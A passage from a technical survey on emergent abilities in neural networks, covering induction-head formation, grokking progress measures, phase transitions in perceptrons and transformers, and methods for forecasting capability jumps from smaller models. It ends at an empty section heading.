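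The change is large enough to show in an average over all text, and it doesn't depend on a threshold metric. It takes up only 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training, but by the end of it the model has had twice as much training as at the start.

One-layer models cannot form ordinary induction heads, and they showed no such change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to form these heads, one-layer models showed the change too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team had only about 15 saved copies of the model from each training run and did not remove any heads.

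It is less clear whether the heads themselves form suddenly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tracks four measures in one model, two of single heads and two of the whole model's ability to complete a repeated sequence. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, including the average rank of the correct token, which can improve long before the model ranks that token first. But Barez and colleagues describe experiments in simpler settings in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and a sharp change arose only from their combined effect.

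### What hidden progress proves

Training moves weights in small steps, so researchers can always find some internal quantity that changes gradually before a jump. For example, the distance between the current weights and the final ones usually shrinks gradually, whatever the network is learning. A progress measure is informative only if it tracks something the ability depends on. The removal experiments of Nanda and colleagues and the interventions of Gopalani and Hu meet that standard, at least for small networks trained on a single task.

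These results support the idea that gradual change inside a network can lead to a sudden change in performance, but not the more specific claim that the researcher's scoring rule creates the jump. In grokking, sparse parity and induction heads, the loss also changes suddenly, and researchers find the gradual quantity only when they look inside the network, so anyone who relies on the network's outputs would see a sudden change.

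Hidden progress is also hard to use as a warning. Restricted loss requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, so they could not have calculated it at epoch 5,000. They acknowledge that their measures do not predict when the change will happen. Barez and colleagues find that researchers usually derive a measure from a completed mechanism and apply it to earlier copies of the network, and that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective.

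Barak and colleagues derived their measure from theory, and Naidu and colleagues took theirs from textbook algorithms, so neither measure came from a finished network. But both groups already knew how to solve the task. For complex tasks, as noted on Windows on Theory, we may not know how to break them into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved them.

### Warnings issued in advance

Several researchers have proposed general signals of a coming change that can be measured without knowing its mechanism. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that the curvature of the loss around the current weights rises sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before a network groks. Blocking the weight changes involved prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

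*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses an entropy measure that falls before grokking, and fits a formula for the number of steps left. The formula explains about half of the variation. The paper reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first moment the prediction is within 20 per cent of the true value. Nobody watching the run could recognize that moment, because they would not yet know when grokking would happen. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a rival signal, says that such spectral measures generally give little warning.

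A reliable warning signal must also be absent in runs where the ability never develops. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested a spectral signal that seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance. On new runs, with the criteria fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms for networks that never generalized.

Forecasts of induction heads have done better. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula that requires only the batch size B (the number of text segments per training step) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each segment):

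number of steps before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 23 per cent. Predicted and observed values, converted to tokens, correlate at 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size makes no significant difference. However, the effect of context length depends on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified task in which training time grows with the square of the context length.

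The formula gives the same answer for every seed. Howe tried to forecast individual runs by watching for the previous-token head, which has to exist before an induction head can work. In 30 small transformers that differed only in seed, the order in which this head appeared almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned to copy repeated sequences (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the way to the change. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

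Howe then fixed the rule before training any new networks. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the previous-token head. This was correct for 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in either test for networks that could not learn the ability because their training data contained no repetition.

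The rule failed in two further experiments. In the first, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself, then removed the repetition that induction heads need. The previous-token head still formed, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the head eliminated the false alarms. In the second, halving either the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the appearance of the head and that of the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. The ability appeared within a range around this ratio in all five runs at a new learning rate.

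This is the best evidence so far that a progress measure can predict a sudden change instead of explaining it afterwards, but it covers one ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Howe also found the previous-token head forming before the ability in public Pythia and OLMo models, but there are too few comparable runs of those models to test the forecasts. Howe knew which head to watch because earlier researchers had already analysed induction heads in finished models, so the method can predict a familiar ability in a new run but not one that nobody has seen before.

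## Are any of these changes phase transitions in the physical sense?

In physics, a phase transition requires an order parameter and must become abrupt as the system grows without limit. Mathematicians have proved that at least one learning system, far simpler than a language model, meets this standard.

### A perceptron that learns all at once

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. In the binary version, every weight is also +1 or −1. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second one, the student, has to find weights that reproduce the labels. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap r between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical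 Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the student's error rate on new inputs is

error = arccos(r) / π,

so an unrelated student is wrong half the time.

In 1990 Györgyi and other physicists calculated that a large student of this kind reaches the right answer abruptly. A typical student that fits all its examples still makes many mistakes on new inputs until α passes a critical value, after which it makes none.

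In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues describe such jumps as a competition between entropy and energy. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible students with a given error rate, and energy measures how quickly the examples rule those students out. A student with error rate ε agrees with the teacher on m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For perceptrons with 1,000 weights, this gives roughly the following numbers.

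| Error rate | Students with that error rate | Expected survivors after 1,000 examples | After 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10% | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25% | 10¹⁸¹ | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 40% | 10²⁸⁰ | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁻⁵³ |

The students closest to the teacher are ruled out first because there are so few of them. Changing a single weight out of 1,000 raises the error rate to 2 per cent, and 1,000 examples will almost certainly include one that such a student gets wrong. A student therefore cannot approach the teacher by small improvements. The last wrong students to be ruled out have error rates of about 25 per cent, and after that only the teacher's own weights fit the examples.

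The table gives the number of survivors averaged over all possible training sets, and a few unusual sets with enormous numbers of survivors can dominate that average. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that the average number of wrong survivors vanishes only above 1.448 examples per weight. An earlier proof, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, required 2.0821. A typical training set eliminates the wrong students with fewer examples per weight. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the physicists' formula for this typical case is correct.

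Barbier and colleagues put the threshold at about 1.249, while *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives 1.245, which matches the numerical solution of the formula. Just below the threshold, a typical student that fits every example has an overlap of 0.69 with the teacher and gets 26 per cent of new inputs wrong, and just above it the error rate is zero.

The jump also occurs when training is noisy. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process with a temperature. According to *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, the binary perceptron still jumps from poor to perfect generalization at very high temperatures, but needs more examples to do so.

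The jump depends on the weights being restricted to two values. Barbier and colleagues found only a smooth fall in error for a perceptron with continuous weights. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) likewise reports that with continuous weights and a smooth training error, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. A student with continuous weights can always move a little closer to the teacher. Ordinary neural networks also have continuous weights, so the perceptron's transition does not necessarily carry over to them.

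The threshold of 1.245 also concerns which weights fit the examples, not how to find them. Barbier and colleagues analysed an efficient algorithm called approximate message passing and found that it generalizes perfectly only above 1.493 examples per weight. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better between the two thresholds. With this algorithm, the jump to perfect generalization therefore takes more examples than are needed in principle to determine the weights.

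Barbier and colleagues found an even starker jump for a rule based only on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. With the cutoff set so that both labels are equally common, the best possible student does no better than guessing below one example per weight and makes no mistakes above it. No student could succeed with fewer examples, because each label supplies at most one bit of information and each weight takes one bit to specify. Message passing needs 1.566 examples per weight. When they trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on the same rule, it learned only an approximation, even with far more data.

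### A copy head that forms at a critical amount of data

Lavie and colleagues' theory predicts a phase transition in their single-layer copying network, even though the network's weights are continuous. The network learns an attention head that corresponds to the previous-token head needed for induction. One order parameter in the theory measures the strength of the copying pattern, and another measures how evenly attention spreads over the whole sequence.

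The type of transition depends on how the network turns attention scores into attention weights. Softmax, the standard method, produces positive weights that add up to 1. A softmax network therefore starts by attending evenly to everything, and more copying always means that attention is less evenly spread, which leaves only one free order parameter. The energy has one minimum with little copying and another with a lot. The two are equally deep at about 300 training sequences, and with more data the lowest point jumps from the first to the second, which makes the transition first-order.

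Linear attention uses the raw scores, which can all be zero, and at first the layer contributes nothing. Evenly spread attention then grows continuously from zero, in a second-order transition. Lavie and colleagues are inconsistent about where this happens, since their formula gives about 23 sequences but their account of the experiments gives about 100. From roughly 320 sequences onwards, copying gradually replaces evenly spread attention. This second change is a crossover because it has no exact symmetry left to break. Flipping the signs of both order parameters leaves the energy unchanged, but the network has already broken that symmetry by settling on one sign.

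The loss itself drops abruptly at the softmax transition, so a threshold metric cannot have caused the jump. A network with linear attention learns the copying pattern gradually on the same task and with the same loss, so the difference must come from the network.

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory by training networks with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and with a form of Bayesian sampling. The sampling method adds noise to each training step so that, over time, the network visits different sets of weights about as often as the theory predicts. Results from both methods closely matched the predicted order parameters, except that the sampled linear networks deviated for a while near the crossover. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck in the wrong valley, and the reported results exclude them. With softmax, every run reached the lowest valley.

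The derivation assumes a single layer with one head, tokens drawn independently and with equal probability, and training on the correct outputs instead of on ordinary next-token prediction. It also takes the width of the network to infinity, followed by the length of the sequences and the noise level, and averages over all possible data instead of using a particular training set. The amount of data needed for the softmax transition grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of L tokens, so going from 25 tokens to 100 would take about eight times as many sequences. Experiments with different lengths and vocabularies confirmed where the drop occurs but did not measure whether it narrows as the system grows, so only the derivation supports the claim that it becomes a true discontinuity.

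The theory also describes networks that have finished training on a fixed amount of data, whereas the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models appeared partway through training. The bump could have the same cause as the change the theory describes, because a language model sees more data as it trains. But Lavie and colleagues point out that a formula for how long training takes isn't enough to show that a change is a phase transition, because a crossover can also have a well-defined timescale.

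### First-order theories of grokking

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, apply a similar theory to grokking. They vary the noise in training, the number of examples or the width of the network, and let each network train until it settles. Training time is therefore not a variable in the theory, although Hong and Hong say that in this theory the transition can occur as training time increases.

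Their first model is a network with one hidden layer that learns from a teacher whose output depends on a single direction in the input, mostly linearly but with a small cubic term. The order parameter is how closely each neuron's weights align with the teacher's direction. When the noise is high, all the neurons scatter around zero alignment. As the noise falls, a second valley becomes equally deep at an alignment of about 1, but only some of the neurons move into it. Each neuron that moves reduces the network's remaining error, which reduces the benefit of moving another. This feedback keeps the two valleys equally deep over a range of noise levels, while the share of neurons in the new valley gradually rises.

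Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour. Droplets form, but if all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure that made them form would drop, so vapour and liquid coexist until the volume shrinks further. Physicists call this a mixed phase, and it means a first-order transition need not produce a jump in performance. Each neuron is in one state or the other, but the network's output changes continuously, with a kink where the first neurons switch.

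To test this, they trained 200 networks, starting with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples and scaling everything up together. As the networks grew, a sharp kink developed in the learned cubic term at a noise level of about 0.18, as the theory predicts. This comes close to a physicist's test for a phase transition, because it checks that the change sharpens as the system grows. The transition also matters in practice. Under a standard theory of infinitely wide networks, in which neurons don't adapt to the teacher, learning the cubic term would take about half a million examples, more than 100 times as many as these networks used.

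The link to grokking is weaker. The second model covers modular addition, but its training set contains every possible pair of numbers, so there are no unseen sums to generalize to. For a prime of 401, the mixed phase runs from a noise level of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the network's error falls by 30 per cent over that range. These figures come from solving the equations numerically, with an unusual form of weight decay chosen to simplify them. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, although they report the same changes inside networks trained on limited data, where the gap does appear. Their theory of how neurons come to specialize is convincing, but it does not explain why generalization arrives so long after memorization.

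### Testing grokking by size

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested grokking with finite-size scaling, a physics method that compares the same curve at several system sizes.

One check uses the Binder cumulant, which summarizes how an order parameter m varies between repeated measurements:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages. For a large magnet, U is 0 in the hot phase, where m fluctuates around zero in a bell curve, and 2/3 in the cold phase, where m is close to one of two opposite values. At a continuous transition, U has nearly the same value at every size, so curves for different sizes cross at one point. A crossover produces no such common point. Another check looks at the largest fluctuations in m. At a transition they keep growing with the size of the system, while at a crossover they level off.

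Bi and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo a prime. They treated the prime as the size of the system and the fraction of all number pairs used for training as the control parameter, and they measured fluctuations across 50 seeds. Their order parameter was the logarithm of the ratio between the variation in the network's activations along the five strongest directions and the variation along all the others. It rises when the network organizes its representation around a few patterns. They ran a broad sweep of 6,500 training runs and a fine one of 3,300.

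| | Broad sweep | Fine sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Fraction at which Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Preference for a transition (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite size | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

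The order parameter rose more steeply as the prime increased, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size. Subtraction and multiplication, tested only in the broad sweep, also gave clustered crossings, but at somewhat different fractions.

Bi and colleagues fitted the peak fluctuations with a power law in the prime p, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They can be compared by AIC, a measure of fit that adds a penalty for each fitted number. Both formulas have two fitted numbers, so the difference in AIC depends only on their errors. If each prime counts as one data point, the levelling curve's squared errors were 2.4 times the power law's in the broad sweep and 16 times in the fine one.

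That is a clear preference, but only over this one alternative. The levelling curve starts at zero and cannot grow faster than in proportion to p, so it fits badly if the fluctuations rise faster than that, even if they would level off at larger primes. A crossover could follow an S-shaped curve, which would look like a power law over a narrow range, and the largest prime in the fine sweep is only 2.7 times the smallest.

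Treating the prime as the system's size is also questionable. A larger magnet has more interacting atoms, but Bi and colleagues kept the network the same and made the task larger. They argue that changing the network's width or depth would produce a different kind of system, while changing the prime stays within one family of tasks. They concede that primes would eventually become too large for a network 128 units wide. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, the network must grow with the task, and doubling the prime requires 16 times as many neurons.

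A larger prime also means fewer passes through the data, because every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. With 40 per cent of the pairs, a network could train on each example more than 13,000 times for a prime of 53 but only about 320 times for a prime of 397. Power and colleagues found that grokking takes much longer as the training fraction falls. Some of the runs with large primes may have ended too early, in which case the growing differences between seeds would partly reflect unfinished training. Repeating the fine sweep with several times as many steps would test this.

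The choice of order parameter adds uncertainty. Counting the three strongest directions instead of five gave consistent results, but counting ten weakened the separation at large primes. Ten would be the natural choice for a network like the one Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, which used five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine. The order parameter is also always positive in these experiments, unlike magnetization, which can take either sign. When it varies little between seeds, U is close to 2/3 on both sides of the transition, so a crossing mostly means that two sizes have the same relative spread between seeds. Bi and colleagues also excluded crossings outside the main group before calculating how widely the crossings were spread.

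They could not determine how fast the transition narrows as the prime grows. Estimates of the exponent 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3, so doubling the prime could narrow the transition by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 8. Their results make a transition more plausible than the simplest kind of crossover, but do not establish what happens as the size goes to infinity.

Whether such a transition would be first-order also remains open. The negative Binder values at the two largest primes hint that it would be. A value of −0.67, for example, would result if a fifth of the seeds had a high order parameter and the rest were at zero. But the seeds did not split into two groups at any setting in the fine sweep, and Bi and colleagues leave the question unresolved. The lack of two groups is weak evidence against the first-order transition that Rubin and colleagues describe. In their mixed phase, the two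 groups are neurons within each network. Large networks trained with different seeds would all have about the same share of switched neurons, so the seeds would not split into two groups.

### Which changes qualify

The jump in the binary perceptron has been proved to be a phase transition. The copy head and the two-layer networks of Rubin and colleagues undergo phase transitions in the limits their theories assume, and experiments at ordinary sizes agree with the predictions. Grokking in a standard transformer is a serious candidate. In Lubana and colleagues' work on percolation, the appearance of a cluster that spreads through the training data is a standard example of a phase transition, but they showed only that the network's improvement begins at a predictable time, not that it sharpens as the system grows.

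A change can also be a phase transition without anything unusual happening to performance. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse a linear network that learns from a teacher with a single pattern in its weights. At first the network's weights are random, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix (numbers that measure how strongly the weights vary in different directions) fill a continuous band. During training the band shrinks, and at a critical step one eigenvalue separates from it and carries the teacher's pattern. For large matrices their equations put this at

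t = ln(1 + σ·s^(1/4)) / (−ln(1 − η)),

where σ sets the size of the initial weights, s is the ratio of outputs to inputs and η, which must be below 1, is the size of each training step. With σ and s both equal to 1 and η equal to 0.01, the transition comes after about 69 steps. The loss shows no sign of it, falling by about 2 per cent at every step before, during and after. Park and colleagues report that similar patterns also emerge in deep networks trained on real data. A smooth loss curve therefore does not rule out a phase transition any more than a steep accuracy curve proves one.

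The accuracy jumps that Wei and colleagues collected do not meet the strict definition, because the standard plots don't separate the control parameter from system size. The formation of induction heads in language models hasn't yet been shown to meet it. It has a plausible order parameter and a visible effect on the loss, and Lavie and colleagues supply a theory for half of the mechanism, but nobody appears to have checked whether the change becomes narrower in larger models.

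No one seems to have run a complete finite-size test on any ability of a full language model. Hong and Hong came closest. They treat their word statistics as order parameters and appeal to the theory of Rubin and colleagues to justify calling the change a phase transition, but they had only one size of network, so they could not test whether the change sharpens with size. A proper test would need many seeds at each of several sizes, which takes a lot of compute, but van der Wal and colleagues have already trained suitable Pythia models. Researchers could measure how much induction-head strength varies between seeds during training, and check whether the peak in that variation grows taller and narrower from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

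## Can a jump be predicted from smaller models?

A steep rise in a score can be easy to forecast. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and a model with a billion parameters solves it once in 100. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by 60 per cent, from 11.5 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase in size reduces it by another 60 per cent, models with 10 and 100 billion parameters will succeed 16 and 48 per cent of the time. On an ordinary test, the smallest model would score zero and scores would rise suddenly at larger sizes, but anyone who had measured the two low success rates could have forecast that rise.

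Forecasts can also be wrong when scores rise smoothly. Suppose three models of increasing size score 1.0, 2.7 and 7.0 per cent. S-shaped curves that level off at 100 per cent and at 30 per cent both fit these scores almost perfectly, but five sizes later they predict scores of 92 and 30 per cent respectively.

Forecasts matter because a model might gain a dangerous ability without warning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) names deception, biological risks and malicious software agents as abilities that policymakers need time to prepare for. Wei points out that emergence brings risks as well as abilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety. The two kinds of wrong forecast can also have very different consequences. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model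 may memorize private text, a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, whereas a missed warning means paying for a full model that leaks the text.

### From log-probability to accuracy

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps by replacing accuracy with smoother metrics, but a smoother metric is not necessarily easier to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, went through the calculation behind a multiple-choice score and looked for the step that weakens its link with training compute. The calculation has four steps:

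1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct choice, in competition with everything else it could have written.
2. Turn this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed choices, so that the shares of the listed choices add up to 1. This is called renormalization.
4. Give a score of 1 if the correct choice has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

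In the following example, four models of increasing scale answer the same four-choice question.

| Model | Log-probability of correct choice | Probability of correct choice | Probabilities of wrong choices | Share of correct choice | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.2 | 0.04 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0 |
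| 3 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.16 | 0.20, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0 |

The probability of the correct choice doubles from each model to the next, so its logarithm rises in equal steps and is easy to extrapolate. Renormalization removes this trend because the wrong choices sometimes gain probability faster than the correct one. Models 3 and 4 give the correct choice the same renormalized probability, but model 4 fails because it gives most of the remainder to a single wrong choice.

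Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct choice had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions. Converting it to a probability made no difference, because rank correlations depend only on the order of the scores. After renormalization, about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the proportion was lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

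The Brier score did not restore the correlation because it is calculated from the renormalized shares, which already reflect fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong choices.

These results concern single questions, whereas forecasters usually want the average over a benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not cancel in the average, because the effect of moving probability from one wrong choice to another depends on whether either was competing with the correct one. Average accuracy cannot be worked out from average probabilities, but it can still follow a steady trend when results on single questions do not. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each answered independently, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 40 to 60 per cent over some range of scale. The result on any one question will correlate only weakly with scale, but the average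 will rise steadily, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The study measured correlations and did not test any forecasts, so it explains why results on single questions are erratic better than it explains why benchmark scores are hard to predict.

As a remedy, the researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong choice on every question. The probabilities of correct and wrong choices tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives some hope of finding a pattern. But for any given probability of the correct choice, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether these trends can be extrapolated accurately.

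### When small models sometimes succeed

Tasks with open answers avoid this difficulty. There is no list of wrong choices, and blind guessing almost never works, so a forecaster can extrapolate the success rate itself. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions, using smaller models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast assumed that

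−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began.

The fit requires every model to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and published the plot for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the forecast was almost as accurate for four of the other groups and that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest, but it gives no numerical error for any group.

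The average of the logarithms also differs from the pass rate people usually quote, which is the ordinary average. If a model solves half of a set of problems every time and the other half 1 per cent of the time, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10 per cent, but the ordinary average is 50.5 per cent. Grouping problems by difficulty keeps this gap small but requires a separate forecast for each group.

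This is still the longest-range success on record for a threshold score, and other researchers have struggled to match it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtests a similar formula by hiding the score of the model trained with the most compute and forecasting it from models trained with less. On the benchmark tested, forecasts were useful when some of those models were within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When all of them were further below the target, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

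Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, a method that relies on repeated sampling. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, and trained two series of models on different mixtures of text.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from average scores | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
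| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues cite the error of their best forecast, which was 0.05 per cent of the actual value. The other three question-by-question forecasts missed by 3, 2 and 19 per cent, with the largest miss on the emoji films, the one supposed case of emergence among these tasks. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

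For questions that the small models never solved, the researchers used the loss on a correct answer, which changes smoothly, in place of the missing success rate. They used the easier questions to learn how this loss relates to the success rate, forecast the largest model's loss on each hard question, and converted it into a success rate. They found that loss alone would not have been enough, because questions with the same loss can have different success rates.

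For the five tasks where success accelerated faster than the formula allows, Hu and colleagues fitted the curve afterwards rather than forecasting it. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task and that the best one determines its success. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size cuts the negative logarithm of one mechanism's success rate by 20 per cent, from 5 to 4 to 3.2, and another's by 90 per cent, from 100 to 10 to 1. The first mechanism determines the score at the two smaller sizes, 0.7 and 1.8 per cent, and extrapolating it gives 4 per cent at the third. The second mechanism is better at that size, so the actual score is 37 per cent. This explanation fits the measured curves better than the ordinary formula does, but Hu and colleagues call their test of it superficial. If they are right, even very precise measurements of low success rates will sometimes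 give a wrong forecast, because they measure a different mechanism from the one that determines the larger model's success.

### When every small model is at chance

Repeated sampling does not suit multiple-choice tests, so Snell and colleagues looked for a signal by finetuning small models, or training them further on examples of the task. This moved the onset to weaker models, as in the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The onset moved further with more examples, so Snell and colleagues could measure this relationship and extrapolate it to predict the onset without finetuning.

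They describe the score as flat until the pre-training loss L falls below an onset E, after which it climbs in a straight line:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0).

The onset depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.

For example, if k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, the onset comes at a loss of 2.10 with 1,000 examples and 1.98 with 100. An ordinary prompt with five solved examples counts as D = 5, which gives an onset of 1.83. A forecaster can measure the first two onsets on models that are still guessing when given an ordinary prompt.

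Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with many intermediate versions available. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. The versions with 3 billion parameters were at or near chance on all four tasks, while those with 7 and 13 billion passed the onset before training ended. They fitted the formula only to the 3-billion-parameter models. On every task, the predicted onset was well within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss.

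They then removed the most advanced of the 3-billion-parameter versions to see how early they could forecast the onset. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could do so using models with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to pass it. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, they needed models with about half the compute. The GSM8K result is slightly erratic, since one failed forecast fell between two successful ones.

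In this test a forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to improve on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16 per cent of the problems. They predicted that improvement would begin at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which they convert to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss could change the required size by a factor of two or more. Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

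The method can nevertheless estimate the onset of an ability from models that have not reached it, which extrapolating a flat score cannot do. Snell and colleagues do not know why it works. Finetuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused. They also warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform. Its lead of a factor of four is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast, and they think high-stakes decisions may need a lead of 1,000.

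### How often the curves hold

Most published forecasts concern tasks that the forecasters chose. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho tested how often a simple formula fits across a whole collection of 46 tasks, which Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to argue that performance scales predictably. The usual formula, in which the score is a linear function of the exponential of the loss, fitted closely on 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, was noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

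Some of the irregular tasks might look regular with other models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second research group and found that three had differently shaped curves. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set of results but not in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer choices. The figure of 39 per cent may therefore differ in other experiments, but forecasters still cannot assume that a curve will be regular. Berti and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues also found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable.

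The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models looked better than the C4 models when the loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

Badly tuned small models also cause forecasting errors. In later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They could not fit a reliable scaling law for the loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size. A scaling law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so careless tuning distorts the points from which a forecaster extrapolates.

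Even after thorough tuning, small errors in a scaling law grow as it is extrapolated further. Lourie and colleagues compared scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The laws agreed near the data and diverged further out, mainly because the estimated floor of the loss varied so much. For example, suppose the loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0 over one tenfold increase in scale. Floors of 1.5 and 2.0 both fit, but after a further thousandfold increase, the predicted loss is 2.13 with the lower floor and 2.30 with the higher one. That difference is larger than the gap of 0.15 that Snell and colleagues estimate between LLaMA 2 and the onset of emergence on APPS.

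### Choosing a training recipe

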